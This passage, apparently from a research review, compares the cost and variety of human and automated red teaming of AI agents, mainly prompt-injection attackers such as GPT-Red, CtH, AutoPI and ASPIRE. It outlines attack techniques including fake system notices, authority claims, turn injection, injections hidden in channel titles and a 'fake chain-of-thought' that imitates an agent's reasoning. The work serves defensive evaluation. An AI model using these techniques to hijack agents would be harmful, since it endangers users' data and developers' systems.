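The table also leaves out the cost of supervision. A member of the research team watched ARTEMIS the whole time, ready to stop it, while someone from the university's IT department monitored the network. One observer at $60 an hour would raise the hourly cost of the cheap version from $18 to $78. Tests on a copy of an AI agent with simulated accounts should need much less supervision than tests on a live network.

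Invalid reports also cost money. Seven of ARTEMIS's 22 reports were wrong, compared with two of the professionals' 71. In one case, ARTEMIS took a web server's normal response to a failed login as proof that a default password had worked, though a person looking at the page would have seen the login form again.

The ten professionals' 69 valid findings include repeats and cover 49 different vulnerabilities. Most of the 49 were each found by only one or two people. Ten hours of the mixed version of ARTEMIS cost about as much as ten hours of one professional at salary rates, so a fair comparison with ten professionals would use ten runs of ARTEMIS. Lin and colleagues ran each version once, so it is unknown how many new vulnerabilities another nine runs would have found.

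The ranking also depended on the scoring, which gave extra credit for severe flaws and technically difficult attacks. ARTEMIS would have come third if only the number of valid findings had counted. Lin and colleagues say the study, which had ten people and one network, was too small for statistical tests. The professionals also had less time than the one or two weeks most penetration tests take.

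### Why the studies disagree

The three studies of attacks on language models disagree partly because they compared different things:

| Study | What the human figure counts | What the automated figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Crucible | challenges solved by one person working by hand (47.6%) | challenges solved by one person using any automation (69.5%) |
| *The Attacker Moves Second* | scenarios that anyone broke (100%), or that the best person broke (75%) | scenarios broken by one search of up to 800 queries (69%) |
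| GPT-Red | probably the average finished attack (13%) | GPT-Red's final attack after testing drafts (84%) |

Human testers compare better with machines when their results are pooled than when they are averaged. In the same contest, the same group of people attacking the same model could score 13% by averaging and 70% or more by pooling. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that red teaming has no standard definition of success, and argues from this that automation should assist human judgement, not replace it. The lack of agreed measures is at least a good reason not to dismiss a team of testers because of one headline figure.

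The automated attackers also improved greatly between the studies. Crucible's users mostly wrote their own scripts in 2024 and early 2025. Nasr and colleagues built a search around Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and then had a very large amount of further training. Wallace and colleagues isolated the effect of that training by giving GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 the same tools and the same ten tasks, which involved stealing data from a coding agent. Both made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept making progress. So some of the shift towards machines is probably real.

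The software around a model also affects how well it does. GPT-5 came seventh in the network test when it ran inside ARTEMIS, eleventh inside OpenAI's own coding tool Codex, and last of 15 inside a simpler research program. A company whose testers do better than one weak automated attacker has therefore learned little about automation in general.

Differences in budget are the hardest to correct for afterwards. Success rates don't account for the contestants' unpaid hours or the cost of training GPT-Red. In Crucible, attackers chose how long to continue, so those who gave up early lowered the results for their method.

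The evidence suggests that by mid-2026 the best automated attacker could beat a typical individual human attacker on scenarios that someone else had defined. It doesn't show that the same program could beat a large group of people working on the same target. It also doesn't show buyers which method breaks more scenarios for the same money.

### An experiment at equal cost

A direct test would give hired testers and an automated attacker the same amount of money for each scenario. It could work as follows:

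1. The organisers write 60 new scenarios for one current agent, covering email, browsing and coding. Neither the testers nor the developers of the automated attacker see them in advance.
2. Both sides get the same description of the agent and its defences, the same place to insert text and the same feedback after each attempt.
3. Each side has $200 per scenario. Labour, model use, runs of the target and the checking of results all count towards it.
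4. The organisers assign scenarios to testers at random, and each scenario goes to one tester. The automated attacker may restart as often as its budget allows.
5. An attack counts only if it works in at least half of ten fresh runs, as judged by the same program for both sides.
6. The organisers record spending at every success, so they can plot the share of scenarios broken against cost.

At $60 an hour, $200 buys at most three hours and 20 minutes of a tester's time. At the British supplier's rate of £1,600 a day, or about $260 an hour, it buys 46 minutes. If an automated attempt costs ten cents, it buys up to 2,000 attempts. Since the price of labour could decide the result, the organisers should run the test at the rate a developer would pay and publish the testers' hours so that others can substitute their own rates.

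Training an attacker like GPT-Red would cost far more than any budget of this size, so the organisers could publish two curves. One would exclude set-up costs, for a developer who already has the attacker, and the other would include a share of those costs.

Sixty scenarios per method would be enough to detect a large difference. If one method breaks 70% and the other 90%, the result would be statistically significant about four times in five. Detecting the gap between the search program and the best contestant in *The Attacker Moves Second* (69% versus 75%) would take almost 900 scenarios per method. Using the same scenarios for both methods would reduce these numbers somewhat. Because testers vary in skill, it would be better to hire 20 people for three scenarios each than three people for 20 each.

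The experiment should include a third group that combines the methods. Because the search program plateaus early, this group could run it first, stop it when it no longer makes progress, and give the unbroken scenarios to people. Suppose the program costs $20 per scenario and breaks 41 of the 60. Running it on all 60 costs $1,200, and spending $200 of a tester's time on each of the other 19 adds $3,800. The total of $5,000 is less than half of the $12,000 it would cost to have people attack all 60.

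People could also direct the program from the start. Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that people had found and it had missed, and it found each one with at least one level of hint. Its main difficulty was finding the right place to look, which a tester might be able to point out in a few minutes.

All three groups together would cost at most $36,000, plus the work of writing the scenarios. The $36,000 is less than the $40,000 in prizes for the Gray Swan contest where OpenAI got its human figure.

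## How many of the attacks found are different

When Damianakis and Psounis gave the trained attacker CtH up to 100 attempts per scenario, it succeeded in 87% of the AgentDojo scenarios, or more than 800. Over 99% of the successful injections they could label claimed some kind of authority, and 95% argued that the agent had an obligation to act. A developer who paid for all 800 would mostly have bought variations of the same idea.

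The other attackers also repeat themselves. PIMiner used its most common technique in 93% of its successful attacks and its next two in more than 70%. AutoDojo relied on five techniques, each of which appeared in more than three quarters of its successes. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, all four of AutoDojo's successful attacks used the same text. This is expected of programs built to succeed as often as possible, since reusing a technique that worked is usually the quickest way to break the next scenario.

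Whether two attacks count as different depends on which changes matter. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), which introduced the PIAtlas catalogue, distinguishes an injection's construction, meaning how its text gets the model to comply, from its goal and how it reaches the agent. A fake system notice has the same construction whether its goal is a bank transfer or the deletion of a file. Counting wordings would be useless because there are about 10^250 possible texts of 50 tokens, and a program can keep rewording one trick for as long as someone pays to run it.

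Researchers have measured the variety of attacks by the distance between their texts, by how many techniques on a fixed list they cover, and by how many combinations of consequence, method and environment they cover. The choice of measure can change which attacker looks best.

### Distance between texts

An encoder model can turn each attack into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. The average distance between the lists is a score for variety. This method needs no catalogue, so the score could in principle reflect a kind of attack that nobody has seen before.

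Beutel and colleagues (2024) trained an attacker that earned rewards for variety as well as success in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. The variety reward raised the variety of its injections against agents to nearly that of a model that writes attacks from a single prompt, so it may mostly have restored variety that training for success tends to remove. Beutel and colleagues found diversity hard to measure, so they also printed example attacks for readers to judge.

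An attacker can also raise its score without finding anything new. Damianakis and Psounis cite experiments with RL-Hammer, another attacker trained by reinforcement learning, in which changing capitalization and adding irrelevant opening words increased the measured distance between attacks.

Even an honestly computed score can mislead, because ordinary encoders respond mainly to a text's topic. Two fake system notices about different topics may be further apart than a fake notice and an emotional plea about the same bank account. Damianakis and Psounis reduced this problem by instructing an encoder to represent how a text is constructed. When they grouped attacks by the resulting distances, agreement with the PIAtlas labels was about halfway between chance and a perfect match.

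Distances between texts also don't always reflect differences in what the agent does. *T-MAP* (2026) describes an attacker that tries to make agents carry out harmful requests from their own users, which is a different problem from indirect prompt injection. The study compared it with four simpler methods, which all had the same average similarity between the meanings of their prompts (0.52) but achieved real harm through anywhere from 1.2 to 12.8 different tool sequences per environment. Part of the reason is that the similarity score included failed prompts, and it is easy to generate varied prompts if they don't have to work.

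### Coverage of a list of techniques

Technique coverage avoids most of these problems. Changing the capital letters in an attack does not increase coverage, because the technique stays the same. The measure also gives a developer a list of which techniques worked and which didn't.

To compare the techniques each attacker used, Damianakis and Psounis took the first successful injection from every broken scenario and had Claude Opus 5.5 read it three times, each time in a fresh session. The model saw only the injection's text, not the attacker's name or intended technique. They counted a technique if the model identified it in at least two of the three readings.

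The results below come from the attackers' longest runs against the Qwen agent, in which the rivals had more than an equal budget. To adjust for the number of successes, the last two columns use 98 successes drawn at random from each attacker. The final column gives the Vendi score, which uses text distance to estimate how many distinct texts there are among the 98. The score would be 1 if the texts were all identical and 98 if they had nothing in common.

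| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, of 34 | Techniques among 98 successes | Distinct texts among 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, first sweep | 24.4% | 26 | 21.3 | 6.7 |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 42.9% | 31 | 22.9 | 9.7 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the seed | 68.2% | 20 | 14.9 | 8.0 |
| PIMiner | 65.4% | 22 | 20.4 | 9.7 |
| CtH | 87.4% | 21 | 16.5 | 5.9 |
| AutoDojo | 62.2%, without workspace | 21 | 18.9 | 3.4 |

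The full sweep found working attacks for 31 of the 34 techniques. CtH broke about twice as many scenarios but covered only 21 techniques, and PIMiner, which also broke more scenarios than the sweep, covered 22. The first sweep alone covered more techniques with 230 successes than CtH did with 788.

The two measures of variety rank some of the others differently. AutoDojo's 98 successes contain more techniques than those from AutoPI's seed rewriting (18.9 against 14.9), but less than half as many distinct attacks by text distance. AutoDojo seems to combine many techniques in one text and then reuse that text.

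### Scoring AutoPI on its own catalogue

AutoPI generates its attacks from PIAtlas, and the same two researchers made both. AutoPI's high coverage could therefore reflect the scoring system more than real variety in its attacks.

The labels depend only on the text, so a technique AutoPI was meant to use counts only if it appears there. Of the lines from the first sweep that broke a scenario, 73% showed the intended sub-technique and 78% showed the intended broader technique. The rest were counted as something else or not counted.

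Damianakis and Psounis also compared the attackers at equal numbers of successes, which cuts the full sweep's lead over PIMiner from nine techniques to 2.5. The lead grows to about five when they leave out the scenarios that AgentDojo's own seed can break. By text distance, which doesn't use the catalogue, the full sweep and PIMiner are level. With a second encoder, PIMiner leads with 13.9 distinct texts against at most 11.8 for the full sweep. When those scenarios are left out, the full sweep leads with both encoders. These checks are good evidence that AutoPI's attacks are more varied than CtH's and AutoDojo's, but its advantage over PIMiner is less certain.

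The order reverses on IPI Arena, a much smaller benchmark. Eight successful attacks from PIMiner use 16.9 different techniques, compared with 13.5 for CtH and 8.8 for AutoPI's full sweep. This is mainly because a typical PIMiner injection there combines about five techniques, while one from AutoPI uses fewer than two. PIMiner also leads on AgentDojo when each attacker has only eight successes, but AutoPI overtakes it by the time each has about 60.

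More generally, when an injection that combines five techniques succeeds, the measure credits all five, although one alone may have caused the success. AutoPI's short lines are better evidence that a particular technique works, because they contain less other text that could explain the success. Its successful lines had a median length of 31 words, compared with 112 for PIMiner and 219 for CtH.

The labelling may also have missed some of the variety in the rivals' attacks. Anthropic's safety filter stopped some of the labelling calls, so Damianakis and Psounis had to exclude about 10% of PIMiner's broken scenarios and 5% of CtH's. If the filter tends to block unusual attacks, the exclusions removed some of the attacks most likely to raise those two attackers' variety scores.

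None of the checks accounts for AutoPI aiming at every item on the list when its rivals don't. A fairer test would use a list that none of the attackers had seen, but Damianakis and Psounis have not yet run AutoPI with a different list. A fixed list also leaves out any technique that its makers didn't know about.

A coverage score counts a technique as found after one success, so it is a poor measure of how dangerous the technique is. In a Google DeepMind test that Damianakis and Psounis cite, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood the attacker in 60% of scenarios when the attacker could use any technique, but in only 36% when it had to use turn injection, which makes planted text look like part of the conversation. The attacker with free choice had apparently not made full use of turn injection, but a coverage score would have given it full credit for that technique after one success.

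An attacker can also fill a grid with little effort. *T-MAP* sorts attacks by eight kinds of risk and eight styles. According to the paper, a program could fill most of the 64 cells by restating the same sequence of tool calls in different styles, so *T-MAP* also counts distinct tool sequences.

### Coverage of consequence, method and environment

A developer needs to know where an injection can be placed as well as how it is constructed. In one ASPIRE test, the injection was in the title of a Slack channel that contained no messages, and the agent invited outsiders to the workspace after reading it. The wording may have been ordinary, but a developer who had only tested injections in messages would have learned that one in a channel title can also work.

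ASPIRE counts a vulnerability as unique if it has a new combination of consequence (what the agent does wrong), method (how the injection gets the agent to do it) and environment (where the injection is placed). At least one test of the combination has to succeed.

They used this measure to compare ASPIRE's two specialised models. Working alone, the model that follows up on promising attacks succeeded in 45.5% of tests and found 24 unique vulnerabilities. The model that looks for new kinds of harm succeeded less often, in 40.0% of tests, but found 81. Together, the two models succeeded in 52.4% of tests and found 96 unique vulnerabilities.

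If the two models ran the same number of tests at the same cost per test, following up cost about 12% less per success but 3.4 times as much per unique vulnerability. A developer who compared only success rates would have picked the worse option for finding new vulnerabilities.

The 96 vulnerabilities involve 43 consequences but only six methods, and some methods are much more common than others. He et al. report a diversity index of 0.674 for methods, which is the probability that two vulnerabilities drawn at random use different ones. Three equally common methods would give almost the same index.

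An estimate of the prices shows how much this matters. ASPIRE ran in seven simulated settings with up to 128 tests in each. At the reported success rates, that is about 410 successes. If the published prices of $0.51 and $2.00 apply to each successful test, the whole search cost about $430, which works out at:

- about $1 per success
- about $4.50 per unique vulnerability
- about $70 per injection method.

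This measure can also be inflated, because ASPIRE proposes many of the consequences itself. Sending a file to a stranger and sending it to a competitor could count as one consequence or two. The exploring model's instructions forbid synonyms of consequences it has already claimed, so He and colleagues clearly saw the risk. What counts as a separate environment is just as flexible. One of the paper's tables lists 27 environments in all, while another lists 40 among the successful attacks.

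Defences can also rank differently by attack success rate than by the number of unique vulnerabilities found. On AgentDojo, a filter called PI-Guard cut ASPIRE's success rate from 52.4% to 42.0%, while MELON only cut it to 51.0%. But ASPIRE found more unique vulnerabilities against PI-Guard (84) than against MELON (78). All six methods still worked against both defences.

### What the next new technique costs

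AutoPI's results let readers track how much compute it takes to find different attacks as a search goes on. Damianakis and Psounis attribute about 29 of the full run's 96 GPU-hours to the first sweep, which leaves about 67 for rewriting the lines that failed.

| | First sweep (29 GPU-hours) | Rewrites (67 GPU-hours) | Rise in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scenarios broken | about 230, at 0.13 GPU-hours each | about 175, at 0.38 each | 3 times |
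| New sub-techniques | 54, at 0.54 GPU-hours each | 24, at 2.8 each | 5 times |
| New techniques | 26, at 1.1 GPU-hours each | 5, at 13 each | 12 times |

From the first stage to the second, the cost of breaking another scenario tripled, while the cost of finding another technique rose twelvefold. At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, a new technique rose from about $2 to about $27. That is still cheap, but a developer who used the first stage's average to budget for the second would have set aside far too little.

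Several things could exaggerate the rise. AutoPI stopped working on a scenario after its first success, so the rewrites were tried only on the harder scenarios. The first sweep had already found 26 of the 34 techniques, leaving only eight to find. The figure of 13 GPU-hours is based on only five discoveries.

Biologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many species they have yet to catch. A standard answer is the Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If a sample contains n animals, and f₁ species appear in it exactly once, then

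chance that the next animal belongs to a new species ≈ f₁/n.

The reasoning is that the number of species seen only once is a good guide to how many rare ones the sample missed. If every species has turned up many times, there are probably few left to find.

For a red team, the animals are successful attacks and the species are techniques. If each success costs c on average, the expected cost of the next new technique is c divided by f₁/n, or c × n/f₁. Since c × n is the total spent so far,

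cost of the next new technique ≈ total spending so far / number of techniques seen once.

Suppose a red team has spent $2,000 on 1,000 successful attacks, and four techniques have appeared only once among them. Each success cost $2 on average, but finding the next new technique will cost about $500.

The estimate assumes that attacks arrive at random from an unchanging source. This assumption fits AutoPI poorly, because AutoPI works through its catalogue in a planned order, but it fits an attacker that has finished learning better. The published data don't include f₁, though the coverage figures give a rough substitute. PIMiner's total rose by only 1.6 techniques between 98 successes and all of its roughly 560 labelled successes, or one new technique per 290 successes. The full sweep's total rose by about eight between 98 and roughly 400 successes, or one per 38.

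Software testers face the same rising costs in fuzzing, which means feeding a program many partly random inputs to make it fail. Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk's 2020 paper on the subject is titled *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*. If five techniques each turn up once in ten successes, another five once in 100 and another five once in 1,000, each batch of five takes about ten times as much searching as the one before, so the cost grows exponentially with the number of techniques found.

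AutoPI's figures fit this pattern, since the run's total compute grew 3.3-fold while it added five techniques. If that rate continued, finding the last three techniques on the list would take about 100 more GPU-hours, or 34 each. But two data points can't establish a curve, and the compute needed for each new technique could also have risen because fewer techniques on the list were left to find.

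The Good-Turing estimate also applies only to what a particular method can find. When AutoPI rewrote the seed, all 20 of the techniques it found had appeared by the 100th attempt on a scenario. With up to 500 more attempts per scenario, it broke more scenarios but found no new techniques. All 34 techniques worked for at least one attacker, so someone relying on that search alone might have undercounted the agent's weaknesses.

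So when a search stops finding new techniques, changing the method is often better than extending the run, though it can also take a lot of compute. The three techniques that the full sweep missed all appeared in successful attacks by the other methods, but those methods' runs took over 400 GPU-hours in total, including CtH's training.

### Who finds new kinds of attack

All the techniques that AutoPI found were already in its catalogue, so they were new only in the sense that a developer might not have tested them. Finding a kind of attack that nobody has described is a different task, and the evidence on who does it best is mostly anecdotal.

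In 2025, Nasr and colleagues looked through the attacks their automated search program had tried, which included encodings, foreign languages, unusual file formats and fake system logs. "At a glance", they saw no completely new strategy that was missing from the literature and the internet. The program kept its best attacks in a grid designed to preserve variety, but the grid sorted them by length and a general diversity score, so it did not directly favour a new technique over a new wording.

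By that December, OpenAI's automated attacker for Atlas had found strategies that were new to the company, though someone elsewhere may already have described them.

The early versions of GPT-Red that Wallace and colleagues trained against a single defender often repeated themselves, since training does little to push an attacker toward a second trick while the first keeps earning rewards. Training against many defenders, especially ones that resist different kinds of attack, can restore variety because no single trick works on all of them and the attacker has to look for each model's weakness.

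In one demonstration, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. These attacks often failed, which suggests that it had learned different strategies for different models. The evidence is indirect, because two wordings of the same trick can also each work on a different model. Wallace and colleagues judged the variety of the final version's attacks by reading them and published no count of techniques, so GPT-Red can't be included in the table with AutoPI and CtH.

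GPT-Red found at least one class of attack that was new to its makers, who call it the "fake chain-of-thought". A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In this attack, the planted text imitates that reasoning, and the agent treats the attacker's instruction as a conclusion it has already reached. Simple commands to ignore earlier instructions appeared early in training, while this class emerged later and worked on a wide range of models.

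Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red found the fake chain-of-thought attack independently and that it was novel at the time, but Ye and colleagues discovered it at about the same time. This suggests that people could have found it too. The attack also shows the limits of measuring coverage against a fixed list. It would probably belong to PIAtlas's structural spoofing class, which covers text made to look as if it comes from a more trusted source. If so, an attacker that had already succeeded with the corresponding technique would not raise its coverage score by inventing this attack.

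Training GPT-Red cost far too much to justify for one discovery, but it also produced a huge supply of attacks. There is no sensible way to decide how much of that cost to assign to the fake chain-of-thought attack.

### How varied human attacks are

Contest data give some evidence about the variety of attacks that people find. Damianakis and Psounis collected more than 440,000 distinct attack instructions from 20 public datasets and labelled several thousand of them using the six classes in PIAtlas. The benchmarks usually used to test agents cover only two to four of those classes. Contestants in LLMail-Inject, Microsoft's email contest, faced working defences and used structural spoofing, disguised wording and social pressure much more than the benchmarks do.

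This supports the view that people try techniques that a standard test set leaves out. But the evidence includes failed submissions as well as successful ones, and only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and one similar contest achieved their goal. A more useful figure would be the number of different techniques among the successful submissions, adjusted for sample size as in the comparison of automated attackers.

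Individual contestants can be as repetitive as any program. One contestant in the Gray Swan contest submitted 63 nearly identical successful attacks. A crowd's attacks may still be varied even if each member relies on one technique. Contest rules also affect variety. Nasr and colleagues offered prizes for the shortest attacks, which rewarded contestants for trimming them, while a prize for the first success with each technique would have encouraged contestants to look for other techniques.

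No published study appears to compare the cost per new technique of human and automated red teaming on the same scale. The Gray Swan contest gives a lower limit on prize money per technique. Even if its 8,648 successful attacks covered all 34 techniques in PIAtlas, the $40,000 pool would come to almost $1,200 for each. AutoPI's full sweep cost about $6 at $2 per GPU-hour.

The two figures measure different things, though. The contest covered 13 models, including some far more robust than AutoPI's target, and its prizes also paid for a comparison of those models. AutoPI started from a written catalogue, and many of its entries describe tricks that people had already found and published. The $6 covers testing a known idea but not the cost of coming up with it.

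Researchers could fill part of this gap cheaply by labelling the contest's successful attacks the same way as AutoPI's. Reading each of the 8,648 attacks three times would take about 26,000 model calls, or $1,300 at an assumed five cents per call. Labelling the 95 attack texts in the public version of the contest's benchmark would take only 285 calls.

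## How the cost of a break changes with effort, target and time

The longer a red team searches, the more it pays for each new technique and each newly broken scenario. How fast this cost rises depends on the attacker and on the model that runs the agent. Costs also change over time as tokens get cheaper, attackers improve and developers harden their models.

### What extra attempts buy

Damianakis and Psounis gave CtH 100 attempts at each of the 949 AgentDojo scenarios, with the agent running on Qwen. It broke 42.6% of them on the first attempt, 84.1% within 41 attempts and 87.4% within 100. Each attempt took 1.8 GPU-seconds, leaving training aside, which gives these costs for each extra percentage point:

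| Attempts | Points gained | GPU-hours | Compute per point | Price per point at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42.6 | 0.5 | 40 GPU-seconds | 2 cents |
| 2 to 41 | 41.5 | 19 | 27 GPU-minutes | 92 cents |
| 42 to 100 | 3.3 | 28 | 8.5 GPU-hours | $17 |

Each point cost about 18 times as much in the last stretch as in the middle one. One point is between nine and ten scenarios, so even in the last stretch each scenario cost less than $2.

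Part of the rise comes from unnecessary runs. CtH wrote all its injections in advance, and the researchers ran every one, including those for scenarios it had already broken. If they had stopped at the first success in each scenario, a point in the last stretch would have taken about 1.2 GPU-hours. A point in the middle stretch would have taken less compute too, so the compute per point would have risen somewhere between 4- and 18-fold.

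The rest of the rise occurs because the easy scenarios break early, leaving the hard ones. About 150 of the 949 survived 41 attempts, and about 120 survived all 100. Some of these may be impossible to break. To estimate how many scenarios could be broken at most, Damianakis and Psounis gave the agent each attacker's goal as if the user had asked for it, and counted the goals it achieved at least once in 50 runs. If a model can't carry out a task for its own user, an attacker is unlikely to make it do so with planted text, and further attempts are likely to waste money.

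Returns on money spent also diminish, at least on the hacking challenges that Kassianik and colleagues used. With a cap of $0.80 per run, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of them at $1.03 per solved challenge. Raising the cap to $2.10 increased its success rate to 86.4%, but each extra solved challenge cost about $4.60. GPT-5.5 benefited little from the higher cap, because most of the challenges it could solve cost less than $0.80.

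### Attackers that learn between attempts

CtH gets no feedback between attempts, so it lacks the advantage that Wallace and colleagues measured for attackers that adapt to earlier results. That advantage came from feedback alone, without training the attacker.

On the ten data-theft tasks, the trained attacker, GPT-Red, pulled ahead of GPT-5.5 only after the easy tasks were done. A developer who ran a short trial would have seen no reason to pay for GPT-Red.

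When an attacker learns during a search, its later attempts take more computation because it has more to process. According to Damianakis and Psounis, PIMiner's attempts start at about 2,500 generated tokens and average 11,500 over a long search. It broke 57.3% of the AgentDojo scenarios within 32 attempts and 65.4% within 100. Their token counts imply that each percentage point gained took about 0.9 GPU-hours in the first 32 attempts and about 14 in the remaining 68.

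PIMiner is also slower, because it has to finish one attempt on a scenario before starting the next, while AutoPI works on many scenarios at once. In one set of runs, two GPUs produced about 100 AutoPI attempts a minute but only two PIMiner attempts, so the same number of queries can cost much more with PIMiner.

### The same attackers on a harder target

Damianakis and Psounis also ran their attackers against Claude Haiku 5.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, on a sample of 97 AgentDojo scenarios. No attacker broke more than six of them, or 6.2%. Dividing all the attempts by the scenarios broken shows how much harder the attackers had to work:

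| Attacker | Attempts per broken scenario, Qwen | Attempts per broken scenario, Haiku 5.5 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full sweep | 750 | 7,400 | 10 times |
| AutoPI, rewriting the seed | 350 | 9,100 | 26 times |
| CtH | 110 | 1,900 | 17 times |
| PIMiner | 64 | 1,200 | 19 times |
| AutoDojo, without workspace | 200 | 400 | 2 times |

AutoDojo looks like an exception mainly because it was limited to fewer attempts on Haiku, 30 per scenario, and so wasted fewer on scenarios it could not break. All the Haiku figures are rough because there were so few successes. Six successes out of 97, for example, is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 13%.

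Breaks also became much more expensive after the first few, which the averages don't show. AgentDojo's ready-made seed broke four of the 97 scenarios on the first attempt, or about one for every 24 runs. AutoPI's full sweep then needed about 44,400 more runs to break another two. At an illustrative two cents a run, the first four breaks would cost about 50 cents each and the next two about $440 each. The published costs leave out Anthropic's fees, so the actual costs are unknown. Damianakis and Psounis did not attack the strongest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, because running four attackers for hundreds of attempts per scenario would have exceeded their budget.

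*Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between two models of the same generation. On AgentDyn's 560 test cases, 69.6% of the finished CtH attacker's injections worked against GPT-5.6 Luna, and it broke 93.8% of the cases within ten attempts. Against the more robust GPT-5.6 Terra, 18.3% of its injections worked, and it broke 45.0% of the cases within ten attempts. The attacker averaged 1.4 attempts per success on Luna and 5.5 on Terra.

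A harder target also raises the cost of building the attacker. During training, the attacker writes a group of K injections for one scenario and learns by comparing their results, so a group teaches it nothing if all of them fail or all succeed. If each injection succeeds with probability s, then

chance that a group is useful = 1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K.

If we take groups of eight as an example, 57% are useful when s is 10%, but only 0.8% are useful when s is 0.1%, so each useful group costs about 70 times as much at the lower rate. When s is practically zero, spending more doesn't help. Attackers that Yin and colleagues trained directly against Luna or Terra never succeeded.

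This is why CtH trained on easier models first, and the choice of those models mattered a great deal. Starting with GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-5 nano cut the attacker's success rate against Luna within ten attempts from 87.5% to 1.4%. Skipping Luna cut its success rate against Terra from 45.0% to 1.6%. The cost of attacking a hard model therefore includes the cost of training on the right easier ones. To limit the risk of wasted training, Yin and colleagues run a cheap check before each stage to see whether the current attacker ever succeeds against the next model, and train only if it does.

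### Paying for the target's tokens

A developer with its own hardware can run its agent at cost, but most outsiders pay the list price for every run. *T-MAP*, which attacks agents with typed requests rather than planted text, ran the same search against agents on nine models. Running the target agent cost from $1.47 per search for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, to $20.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Each search had 364 runs, so these totals come to about 0.4 cents and 5.6 cents a run.

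Opus's tokens cost roughly 55 times as much, but the bill was only 14 times as high, so the Opus agent must have used about a quarter as many tokens. This is probably because it refused more requests, and refusals are short. A robust model can therefore be cheap to query and still expensive to break. The attacker's own models cost about $1.50 in a similar search, so most of the money spent attacking Opus went to the company that makes it.

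The cost also depends on the agent's tools. With GPT-5 mini as the target, a full search cost $3.85 when the agent controlled a web browser and $13.67 when it worked with files. The browser agent read 2.3 million tokens and the file agent read 27.3 million.

### Success rates in system cards

Developers publish their own attack success rates in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from the Japanese site TechFeed, and the figure for Fable 5 from the agency Digital Applied (2026). Damianakis and Psounis cite Google DeepMind's figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the GPT-5.6 figure comes from Wallace and colleagues. All these models now have successors.

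| Model | Test | Attempts per scenario | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1, 10 and 100 | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | newer Gray Swan benchmark | 1 and 15 | 0.5% and 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | newer Gray Swan benchmark | 1 and 15 | 0.2% and 2.0% |
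| Claude Fable 5 | coding, adaptive attacks | 200 | 0.41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | tool use, adaptive attacks | 150 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 | GPT-Red, no system-level safeguards | average over attempts | below 4% |

The rates in the last column don't give a fair ranking of the models, because they depend on the number of attempts and on whether safeguards are on. Opus 4.5's 4.7% is for one attempt, while Opus 4.8's 5.5% is for 15. Opus 4.6's rate at 200 attempts changes by more than 20 percentage points depending on whether its safeguards are on.

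The attacks also differ. The newer Gray Swan benchmark replays 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, while the adaptive tests use attacks written for the model being tested. TechFeed reports that the newer benchmark replaced an older one on which Claude models had come close to perfect scores. The fall from 4.7% for Opus 4.5 to 0.2% for Opus 5 therefore reflects both a better model and a different test. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on the external benchmark for indirect prompt injection, but that comparison is fair only between models run on the same test.

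The unit of a success rate can be unclear. Fable 5's 0.41% could mean that attackers broke 0.41% of scenarios within 200 attempts at each, or that 0.41% of all attempts succeeded. In the second case, if every scenario is equally hard, 200 attempts at each would break 56% of them.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5, running in Anthropic's own software, resisted every attack on its browser agent in 129 scenarios. That is an excellent result, but it is statistically compatible with attackers breaking up to about 2% of similar scenarios.

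Short tests also don't show where returns start to diminish. If attempts were independent, Opus 4.5's 4.7% would have grown to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The real figures were 33.6%, which is close to the prediction, and 63%, which is far below it. Opus 5's rise from 0.2% to 2.0% over 15 attempts is fairly close to the predicted 3%. Nobody can tell from those 15 attempts whether the curve would flatten at 5% or at 50%.

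### Cheap breaks at low success rates

An agent that resists 99.8% of attacks may still be cheap to break when each attempt costs only cents. At Opus 5's attack success rate of 0.2%, a success takes 500 attempts on average. If each run costs 5.6 cents, as it did for Opus 4.6 in the *T-MAP* search, those attempts cost $28. A person who earned $60 an hour and needed a minute for each attempt would cost $500 for the same 500 attempts.

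This price is for a break somewhere in the test set, and breaking a particular scenario may cost far more. The 0.2% is for attacks that people had collected earlier, so an attacker who adapted to Opus 5 might do better.

Failed attempts also have consequences for real attackers that a benchmark leaves out. Damianakis and Psounis point out that every failed attempt risks detection. If a company blocks an account after ten suspicious emails, 500 attempts require 50 accounts, and the price of the attack depends more on accounts than on tokens. A low success rate therefore protects an agent best when someone monitors failed attempts.

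### Prices over time

The cost of a break falls as tokens get cheaper and rises as developers harden their models, because each break then takes more attempts. If the price of tokens halves and the success rate falls to a fifth of what it was, the average break costs two and a half times as much.

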